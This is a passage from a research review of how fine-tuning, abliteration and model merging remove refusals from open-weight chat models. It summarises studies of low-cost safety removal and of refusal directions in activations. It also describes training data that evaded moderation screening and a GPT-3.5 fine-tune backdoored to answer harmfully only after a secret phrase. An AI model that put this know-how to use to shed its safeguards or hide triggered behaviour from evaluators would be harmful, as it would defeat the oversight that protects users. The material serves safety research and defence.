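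The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first paired prohibited requests with answers that fulfilled them. The second consisted of ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the model to take on the identity of an assistant that puts the user's instructions first. The third was ordinary instruction data, used to make models more helpful. It came from Stanford University's Alpaca, Databricks' Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images.

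| Training data | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful, 10 examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Openly harmful, 100 examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| Obedience-shaping, 10 examples (highest result) | 0% → 72.1% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Ordinary: Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Ordinary: Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
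| Ordinary: LLaVA-Instruct | 0% → 18.8% | not applicable |

Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the training examples meant to make the model obedient. A company that relied on these tools to screen customers' training data would therefore have missed them. With an open-weight model, nobody screens the data.

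### Losing refusals by accident

The rows for ordinary data matter most to hobbyists. Someone who trains Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca probably wants a better assistant and may not be thinking about refusals. Yet after this training, the model fully carried out about 53 of 330 prohibited requests, up from 1.

Llama lost only part of its tendency to refuse. After the Alpaca training, its average score was 1.79 on the five-point scale, so most of its answers were still refusals or close to it. Qi and colleagues had used Meta's recommended settings, and the loss tended to be larger when they trained more aggressively. With more passes through Alpaca, however, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 23.0%. They suggest this was probably because the model had overfitted and become worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones.

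In both models, training on each of the ordinary data sets weakened refusals most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suspect that the developers' safety data covered these topics less thoroughly, but they could not check.

How large the accidental loss appears also depends on the test. Qi and colleagues ran some of the same models on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. The Llama model trained on Alpaca went from 0% to 5.2% harmful answers, compared with 16.1% on their own test. Deliberate removal shows up clearly on both tests, and the model trained on 100 harmful examples reached 95.6% on AdvBench.

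### Deliberate removal in more and larger models

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, tested whether the result held beyond Llama. They trained eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples, which took about an hour of GPU time. They then tested the models on 200 questions from three categories they had left out of the training data. They filtered the answers by rule and checked the rest by hand, partly because a model sometimes opened with a refusal but then answered anyway.

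Before the further training, the eight models gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, with both Llama models at 0%. Afterwards, all eight gave them to between 98% and 99.5%. When the team varied the number of training examples for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, 50 examples raised its rate of prohibited answers to 93%, and 500 raised it to 100%. By the team's count, Meta had used about 100,000 examples for the safety training.

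All the training examples were in English, but the change carried over to other languages. On test questions that Yang and colleagues translated, the Llama model's rate rose from under 20% to 98.5% in Chinese and 92.5% in French. GPT-4 wrote both the training and test questions, so they probably resemble each other in style even where the topics differ, which may push the rates up a little.

Yang and colleagues stopped at models with 13 billion parameters because they lacked the hardware for larger ones. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model by training a small adapter instead of all the weights. They used a single graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the data.

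On the researchers' own test, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the modified one refused 5. The modified model also rarely refused requests about copyright, a topic missing from its fine-tuning data. Its score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, went from 62% to 63%, so the fine-tuning had not made it noticeably less capable. For comparison, the researchers tried a simple jailbreak on the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models, which still refused between 35% and 55% of the AdvBench requests.

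They later repeated the experiment on Mixtral Instruct and reported that it worked there too. To count Mixtral's refusals, they had to write a separate list of phrases, including apologies and moral objections. So the model evidently refused some requests, even though Mistral had described it as having no moderation mechanisms. A compliant fine-tune of Mixtral Instruct may therefore have lost some tendency to refuse, though probably much less than a compliant fine-tune of Llama 2-Chat.

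### Newer models

These experiments are three years old, and developers have changed their safety training since. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, on as few as 100 ordinary examples. They tested both models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

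After training on 100 examples from Alpaca, Llama's share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's from 7.3% to 63.6%. Examples from Dolly gave similar results. These figures are not comparable with the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found for the older Llama 2-Chat after Alpaca, because Guo and colleagues trained more intensively and used a different judge with a looser criterion.

Their MMLU scores help explain what happened. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on Alpaca.

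| Further training | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The model that had all its weights trained on 5,000 examples scored barely above that. Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety suffered far more than general ability, which was true with 100 examples. But a drop of nearly 14 points on MMLU is large, and a hobbyist who noticed it would probably throw the model away and start again.

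The LoRA rows are a better guide to what hobbyists do, since most of them train adapters, and the adapters left MMLU scores almost intact. Training on 100 ordinary examples did not weaken Llama's refusals, but training on 5,000 raised its unsafe answers to 44.8%. The same amount of LoRA training raised Qwen's only from 7.3% to 9.1%. Newer models can therefore still lose refusals by accident, but in realistic conditions the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly half of the test requests, and finding out how much a particular model loses requires testing it.

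*RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that LoRA training on school-level maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 2B, though less than training on harmful data did. Maths problems look unlikely to affect refusals, so a hobbyist who trained a model on them would have little reason to check whether it still refuses.

LoRA is not always the gentler method. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), a study of models that take both images and text, found that LoRA versions lost more safety than fully trained ones when the training data contained some harmful examples. When the researchers removed those examples, the two methods did about equal damage, and the models recovered only part of their safety. They guess that LoRA learns faster from a small number of examples, so a few harmful ones do more damage. That would fit Guo and colleagues'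 results, since their data had no harmful examples.

### Size, choice of data and chat template

A model's size does not obviously protect it against deliberate removal of refusals. Removal worked on Llama 2-Chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, at trivial cost compared with building the model. It is less clear whether size protects against accidental loss, because the open-weight models in the experiments on ordinary data have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues say their results may not extend to much larger models. GPT-3.5 did lose refusals after ordinary training, but OpenAI has not published its size.

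Some ordinary examples weaken safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in how the model processed them, or in how they would change its weights. Training on those examples weakened safety, which suggested that finding them and leaving them out could help.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that looked least risky. With one ranking method, 52.7% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. With another method, the figure was 66.7%. Careful selection reduced unsafe answers in five of the six comparisons they made across three versions of the model. But at least 52% of answers were unsafe in all six, so selection can't be relied on. These runs trained all the weights, and selection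 might help more in a gentler run that does less damage to begin with.

The wording around a request can also affect whether a model refuses. A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, and the system prompt sits inside it. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate before any training ranged from 0% to 5.5%, purely because each data set came with a different system prompt. They kept the prompt the same before and after training to isolate the effect of the training, so their figures don't show how much of the loss would remain if someone fine-tuned a model with one template and ran it with another. This mismatch can easily happen by accident with a downloaded model.

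### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest remedy is to add examples of harmful requests with refusals to the new training data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone had raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples lowered it to 21.8%. Adding 500 gave the best result, 19.7%, which still reversed less than half of the increase. Doubling the number to 1,000 brought no further improvement, with a rate of 22.1%.

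Adding safety examples helped more when the fine-tuning data was harmful, since that data had done more damage. Mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Qi and colleagues think this did not fully restore the model's safety because OpenAI had aligned the original model with reinforcement learning, while the fix uses only supervised fine-tuning.

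Results on an open-weight model were better. In *Safe LoRA* (2024), after the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat was fine-tuned on harmful data mixed with safety examples, only 1.21% of harmful requests succeeded. The paper proposes correcting the adapter instead of adding safety examples to the data. On a harmless task, summarising conversations, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score from 34% to around 50%, and the corrected version scored 49%. *RefusalGuard* proposes a modified form of training and reports that it preserves refusals much better than standard LoRA while keeping most of the gain in maths.

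A maker can also repair the model afterwards. Guo and colleagues restored refusals in both of their models, using 10 examples after training on 100 ordinary ones and 50 after training on 5,000. Unsafe answers fell to 0%. Llama mostly kept its general abilities, although one version lost more than ten points on a reading-comprehension test.

A model that refuses everything could also score 0%. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a test that can detect this, with 420 harmful requests and 350 harmless ones, many of which only sound dangerous. The researchers can then check whether a model that refuses the harmful requests also refuses the harmless ones.

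The remedies take little effort and help a good deal if the person training the model wants to keep its refusals and knows that further training can weaken them. They don't stop someone who wants the refusals gone, because anyone training an open-weight model at home can leave out the safety examples.

Testing the finished model is a sensible precaution too, but someone acting in bad faith can get round it. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 with a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on their ordinary test, which rose to 63.3% when a secret phrase followed each request.

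### What the rates measure

Qi and colleagues based their requests on what the companies prohibit. Political campaigning and tailored financial advice count as much as malware, so a harmfulness rate of 80% does not mean that a model would give dangerous help in 80% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess how much real harm an answer could do, which would take experts in each field. A score of 5 does require the answer to carry out the request, not merely to leave out an apology.

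GPT-4's judging is a possible source of error. Four members of Qi's team rated 400 answers and compared their scores with GPT-4's. Agreement was moderate on the exact score from 1 to 5 (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and good on whether an answer was harmful (0.79). The overall pattern is therefore probably sound, but small differences between rates may not mean much.

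Counting refusal phrases is less reliable, particularly for fine-tuned models. Qi and colleagues describe a model that was asked for an article linking vaccines to autism and wrote one concluding that there was no link. GPT-4 classed the answer as harmless, but the phrase counter classed it as harmful because it contained no apology. The phrase counter makes the opposite mistake when a model gives harmful instructions and adds that they are illegal. Overall, it reported more harm than GPT-4 did. After the Alpaca training, it classed 44.6% of GPT-3.5's answers as harmful, while GPT-4 classed 31.8% as harmful.

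*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives a general reason for this. Fine-tuning changes a model's style, so a model may still refuse, but in words that aren't on the list. Lermen and colleagues used phrase lists for most of their results, which may therefore understate how often the modified models refused. Their main result is more reliable because a person also read all 886 of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, and they added any refusals the list had missed.

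Chat models also differ in how often they refuse before any further training, so a fine-tune's refusal rate means little without the original model's. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, as Mistral released it, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests.

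## Why can refusal disappear while other abilities remain?

After Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest Llama 2-Chat model, it refused almost nothing, but its score on the MMLU exam questions did not fall. If refusing and answering those questions depended on the same parts of the model, removing refusal should have lowered the score. Different researchers have looked for an explanation in the way refusals begin, in the weights, or in the numbers a model computes while it reads a request.

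### The opening words of an answer

Chat models refuse in much the same words every time. On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly teaches a model to open with such a phrase. The rest of the refusal then follows from ordinary language skill, which the model already had from pretraining. (Xiangyu Qi, the lead author, also led the 2023 fine-tuning study described earlier.)

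In a test on base models, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write that they can't help rarely go on to help, so a model trained on their writing rarely does either. Starting with only "I apologize" lowered both rates to about 14%, perhaps because people often apologise and then help anyway.

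The next experiment compared base and chat models token by token. For each HEx-PHI request, the researchers had a harmful answer, written by a version of GPT-3.5 that had lost its safeguards. They gave both models the request and the first few tokens of that answer, recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next token, then moved along by one token and repeated the comparison. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

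divergence = Σ p_chat(t) × log[p_chat(t) / p_base(t)]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose an answer could only start with "I" or "Sure". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.54. If the chat model splits two possible tokens 0.55 to 0.45 20 tokens later, and the base model splits them evenly, the divergence there is only 0.005.

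In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the chat model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

A model can look safe despite this, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001 and the rest, given that first token, has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. The model will almost never produce it unaided. But once the model is past the first token, it will probably produce the rest. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of the harmful answers, Llama 2-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

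Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than how to begin a refusal. Annotators write helpful answers or refusals, not answers that start giving dangerous instructions and then break off. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. Once its answers to dangerous requests nearly always begin with an apology, it is rarely penalised for continuing a harmful answer, because it rarely starts one.

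The same account explains why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. Llama 2-Chat gave very low probabilities to the opening tokens of the harmful examples, so those tokens had the largest losses and the most influence on the weight updates. After six updates, the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities had shifted most at the start of the answer.

Qi and colleagues also tried a form of fine-tuning that resists changes, especially to the first five tokens of each answer. With the same kind of harmful examples, it left 4.6% of answers harmful, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter for refusal.

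### Teaching a model to stop partway

The researchers tried to make safety training deeper by training Llama 2-Chat 7B further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. To keep the model helpful, they also included ordinary requests paired with its original answers.

The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, as intended. The model also became much harder to persuade to give harmful answers. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

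| Way of getting round refusals | Llama 2-Chat 7B | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying how software picks each token (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

This reduced helpfulness only slightly. In a standard comparison, judges preferred the deeper-trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model.

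The deeper-trained model held up less well against further training. It lost less of its safety than the original when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary data, but training on harmful examples could still remove that safety. So shallowness can't be the only reason refusals are fragile. The researchers modified a finished chat model because Meta's training pipeline isn't public, and a developer who trained this way from the start might get a different result.

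More recent work suggests that standard methods still produce shallow refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference tuning with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly. It also resisted better when someone supplied a harmful opening.

### A small share of the weights

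Refusals might also be easy to remove because they depend on few weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) by setting selected weights in Llama 2-Chat to zero. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusals and, separately, to following ordinary instructions.

Removing the weights that contributed most to refusals made the 7-billion-parameter model stop refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tests of reading and reasoning fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score about 38%, because several of the tests offer only two options. The weights that matter most for refusing evidently matter for other abilities too. To decline a request for help with fraud, a model has to process the grammar of the request, draw on what it has learned about fraud and produce a coherent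 reply, and it needs these same abilities to answer harmless requests.

In one experiment, researchers removed less than 3% of a model's weights, choosing only those that mattered for refusals and not much for anything else. The model then complied with over 90% of harmful requests, up from none, while its accuracy stayed above 50%.

Wei and colleagues also looked at ranks, the simple patterns of change that LoRA adapters are built from. Changing fewer than 100 of a matrix's 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) was enough to severely weaken refusals. After one such change, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed at 58%. This helps explain why hobbyists can remove refusals with a small adapter.

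Freezing the weights most important for safety during fine-tuning hardly protected refusals, though it should have if refusals depend on a small set of weights. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests, whether the researchers froze nothing or froze the 48% of weights most important for safety. Freezing 67% lowered compliance only to 89%. Freezing helped noticeably only with very little training. With 10 examples, freezing 67% of the weights lowered compliance from 53% to 23%.

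Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes through the model that bypass the old refusal mechanism, which can remain intact but unused. If they are right, the sparseness of the safety weights explains why deleting them removes refusal and leaves other abilities in place, but it is a much weaker explanation of why fine-tuning has the same effect.

The numbers may overstate compliance because the researchers counted refusal phrases, so a damaged model that produced nonsense would count as compliant. The 94% is also far above the 5.2% that Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported on AdvBench after Alpaca training, so Wei and colleagues probably trained more aggressively. They studied only Llama 2-Chat because few other open-weight models at the time had comparably strong safety training.

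### A direction in the model's activity

For every token, a model keeps a list of numbers, called activations. Each layer reads these numbers and adds to their values. In Llama 3 8B and Mixtral, the list has 4,096 numbers.

If a model's internal state were only two numbers, it could be plotted as a point on a graph. Suppose harmless requests put the model, on average, at (3, 1) and harmful ones at (3, 5). The arrow from the first point to the second, which goes straight up, is a direction. A point's height then indicates how close the model is to refusing. Its horizontal position can carry other information, such as whether the request is about cooking or chemistry.

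Moving every point to the same height removes the height difference between harmful and harmless requests, but cooking and chemistry stay as far apart as before. In a real model, the arrow runs at an angle through thousands of dimensions, so no single number in the list stands for refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased it from a model's internal activity, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Together, these results show that the direction affects refusal rather than merely accompanying it. The finding led to abliteration, the community's name for editing a model's weights to suppress the refusal direction without retraining.

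The most direct explanation of how a model can lose refusals and keep its other abilities is that erasing one direction out of thousands leaves nearly everything else in place. The separation is not perfect. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, most benchmark scores barely moved, but scores fell on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The refusal direction may exist before safety training. A 2024 study by Connor Kissane and others, cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found that base models already refuse many requests and that refusal directions found in chat models also work in base models. Safety training would then strengthen a direction learned in pretraining. This supports Hartford's view that Dolphin Mixtral's leftover refusals came from the base model.

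### Several directions, or one with variations

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by averaging model activity over many requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead searched for directions that would control refusal while changing little else. They found more than one such direction in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

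Some of these arrows form a "concept cone". In a cone with two edges, the edges are arrows at right angles that each control refusal, and any mixture of positive amounts of the two also controls it. Infinitely many refusal directions therefore lie between them. A cone can also have more than two edges.

Two directions at right angles might still not be independent. Each layer of a model transforms the output of the one before, so erasing one direction early on can change how strongly the other appears later. The researchers therefore looked for refusal directions that could each be erased without changing the others' effects, and found several. They concluded that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

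Removing the directions they found by searching also did less damage. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B scored 52.8 unmodified, 48.7 with the averaged direction removed and 51.0 with the searched-for direction removed. Some of the harm to truthfulness was therefore avoidable, and came from how the earlier researchers located the direction.

The practical result from 2024 still holds. One direction can be enough to switch refusals off, even if others would also work. But a developer who protected one direction couldn't assume that refusals were safe from being switched off through another.

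Joad and colleagues compared different types of refusal. Models refuse requests that are dangerous, but also ones that are incomplete or that call for an ability or a body the model doesn't have. The researchers computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, or roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart.

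Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly everything. The directions differed in the style of refusal. One made the model stress that it isn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

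In Llama 3, erasing the direction for a single category turned between 14% and 39% of the model's refusals into answers, depending on the category. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 categories together turned 70% of them into answers. With only the safety direction erased, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A model can therefore stop refusing dangerous requests and still decline a request to watch a video.

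To see what the directions had in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. A small core of features appeared in most types of refusal, while a larger number appeared in only one or two types, such as legal disclaimers. This reconciles the two positions fairly well, at least for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A single direction has broad effects because most types of refusal share the core features, but it doesn't capture everything because other features are specific to certain types.

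### Recognising harm without refusing

In the two-dimensional picture, "I cannot" answers and harmful requests were at the same height, so the arrow could represent either a request's harmfulness or the decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2-Chat 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct.

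They looked at a model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the template markers that follow it. Without these markers, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models also refused less. This suggested that the decision to refuse mostly forms at the markers, after the model has processed the whole request.

The model's mistakes indicate that its activity at the end of the request reflects whether the request is harmful, while its activity at the end of the markers reflects whether it is about to refuse. When the model answered a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request resembled that for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the markers, its activity resembled that for harmless requests it answered. The pattern was reversed when the model refused a harmless request.

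This shows only that the patterns exist, so the researchers designed a test in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to opposite replies. They followed harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The right reply is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Pushing the model's activity in the harmfulness direction changed the reply to something like "Certainly", meaning the request could cause harm. Pushing it in the refusal direction still produced "No".

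Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal harmfulness signal. A community fine-tune may therefore answer a dangerous request even though researchers can still measure that signal in its activity. The signal's presence does not establish that the model disapproves of the request or even understands the danger.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that the longer a model continues a harmful answer, the more clearly its activity indicates harm. This signal is weak at the answer's ordinary tokens and shows up strongly only when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. This fits the finding that refusals are shallow, because once a model gets past the opening of its answer, those markers don't normally appear again until the next turn.

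Zhao and colleagues used the leftover signal to build a filter that detected harmful requests about as well as Meta's Llama Guard 3, or better.

### Does Mixtral keep refusal in a few experts?

Refusal might also be concentrated in a few of Mixtral's experts, if its router sent harmful requests to those experts in particular. Studies of other mixture-of-experts models have found experts that the router picks more often for harmful requests. Researchers got models to comply with harmful requests by forcing or blocking the choice of such experts, but in most cases only 20% to 40% of the time.

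In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and the smaller OLMoE. They first counted how often the router ranked each expert top in its layer for 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. A few experts stood out in GPT-OSS and OLMoE, while Mixtral showed a more varied pattern.

They then suppressed refusals while the models ran, using either a direction taken from the activity of a whole layer, as Arditi and colleagues had done, or one taken from the output of a single expert. A GPT-4o judge assessed the answers to 100 harmful requests. The results for Mixtral depended heavily on the system prompt.

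| System prompt | Full answers, unmodified | Full answers, whole-layer direction | Single expert in the same layer, share of whole-layer effect | Single expert from a wider search, share of whole-layer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 92% | 49% | 96% |
| Brief instruction to refuse | 8% | 77% | 9% | 27% |
| Longer prompt with safety guidelines | 6% | 77% | 1% | 94% |

The whole-layer direction works in Mixtral, so a mixture of experts can have the same weakness as other designs. A large effect in the last column shows that an expert's output contains a refusal signal, but other experts may carry it too, because the researchers subtracted the expert's direction from activity that all later layers use.

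The wider search was limited to candidate experts that the router had treated differently for harmful and harmless requests. In Mixtral, these candidates yielded no better directions than experts picked at random. In a preliminary test without a system prompt, directions from the candidates produced full answers 25% of the time on average, compared with 23% for directions from random experts. With the brief instruction to refuse, the candidates did worse than the random experts, at 4% against 21%. The candidates did significantly better only in GPT-OSS. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across experts and layers, and that no small group controls it.

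Some of the refusal behaviour seems to lie outside the experts. When Mixtral had a safety prompt, a single expert from the layer where the whole-layer direction worked best had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the experts may hold refusals learned in training, while the attention layers carry refusals that come from the system prompt, but they haven't tested the attention layers separately.

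Without a system prompt, the unmodified Instruct model gave full answers to fewer than half of the harmful requests, even though Mistral had said it had no moderation mechanisms. The other responses included refusals, but also some incoherent or irrelevant answers. With a brief instruction to refuse, the model gave full answers to only 8% of the requests, which supports Mistral's advice that developers could get moderation from a prompt. Marbut and colleagues tested neither the Mixtral base model nor Dolphin, so it is still unknown which parts of the network produce Dolphin's remaining refusals.

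## How often do the modified models refuse when tested?

Two studies from 2025 tested models that other people had modified and published on Hugging Face, unlike the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, in which the researchers removed refusals from chat models themselves. The modified models answered most harmful requests, whereas ordinary chat models answered about a fifth. However, the modified models still refused fairly often for models called uncensored.

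### Twenty modified models and five originals

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj gave the same 50 requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified chat models. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests and he edited them by hand. They cover dangerous instructions, prejudice, misinformation and conduct that EU or Chinese rules prohibit. All but three are plain requests with no attempt at a jailbreak. He avoided public test sets such as AdvBench in case developers had trained their models on them.

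GPT-5 sorted the answers into six categories. The compliance rate, the share of requests that a model fulfilled wholly or partly, averaged 80.0% for the modified models and 19.2% for the originals. The modified models produced nonsense 2.6% of the time and an error 0.6% of the time, so outright refusals made up about 17% of their answers.

As released, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's answers, complied with 39% of the requests. The other four original models averaged about 14%.

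Compliance did not clearly depend on size, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as larger ones or more often. But only one of the 20 modified models had 70 billion parameters and none had fewer than 14 billion, because Sokhansanj's selection script favoured large and recent models. The most common size in his collection is about 8 billion, so the result may not hold for the models that hobbyists modify most.

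The subject of the request made more difference. The originals complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, while the modified models complied with more than 75%. Compliance rose least on requests for prejudiced content, perhaps because people who remove refusals care less about those. Some requests linked to Chinese rules were for political criticism that would be lawful in most democracies, and even the originals often answered some of these. Like Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rates, the 80.0% therefore doesn't measure how often models gave dangerous help.

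### A preprint, an article and a correction

Sokhansanj's September 2025 preprint gives an average of 74.1% for the modified models and 18.8% for the originals. The article with the higher figure followed in October, after he had changed the judge. The preprint used a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers as the judge. For the article, he labelled 300 answers himself and compared five possible judges with his labels.

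| Judge | Same category as Sokhansanj | Agreed on whether the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (preprint) | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 (article) | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The change of judge probably explains most of the six-point rise. The old judge disagreed with Sokhansanj on 11% of answers, but its mistakes went in both directions, so they would have partly cancelled out. It also seems to have mistaken some good answers for errors, since the preprint reports a notable increase in errors among the modified models and the article reports very few.

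The journal published Sokhansanj's two-page correction to the article on 14 January 2026. The averages of 80.0% and 19.2% come from the original October version, so readers should check them against the correction before relying on them.

Three of the original models in the preprint's sample also appear in modified versions, which allows a fairer comparison than the averages do. By the old judge's count, abliteration raised compliance from 4% to 67% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 12% to 82% for Qwen2.5 32B. A version of the 32B model that was both abliterated and further fine-tuned reached 96%. The DeepSeek model that was already fairly compliant went from 41% to 59%. The size of the change varies a lot with the starting model and the method.

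### Results by method

Lin and colleagues tested more models, 106 in all. They randomly chose 12 uncensored models made by each of the four methods (fine-tuning, abliteration, merging and compression) and added the models these were made from. They classed 84 of the 106 as uncensored and 22 as censored. They gave each model 55 requests, five on each of 11 subjects.

An answer counted as a non-refusal if it contained none of 227 phrases taken from refusal-filtering scripts. By this measure, the uncensored models answered without refusing 69.29% of the time, and the censored models 23.12%. GPT-4o also scored how harmful each answer was, from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged 4.24 and the censored models 1.94. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave similar scores.

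The next table compares the modified models with the models they were made from. Lin and colleagues call the originals "base" models, but many are chat models, and some are already uncensored.

| Method | Non-refusals, before and after | Harmfulness (GPT-4o), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.61% → 77.58% | 1.71 → 4.43 |
| Abliteration | 12.51% → 68.03% | 1.52 → 4.32 |
| Merging | 62.46% → 65.82% | 3.83 → 4.03 |
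| Compression | 71.90% → 68.11% | 4.47 → 4.39 |

Fine-tuning and abliteration make models that usually refuse harmful requests stop refusing most of them. Refusal rates in the last two rows barely change because the starting models already answered most harmful requests. With only 12 modified models per method, a difference of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

Merging changes refusal rates little on average, but the parents of a merged model can differ more widely. In the merge that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, the share of requests not refused was 85.45% for one parent, 47.27% for the other and 58.18% for the merged model. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge, and it refused less than the only parent he tested.

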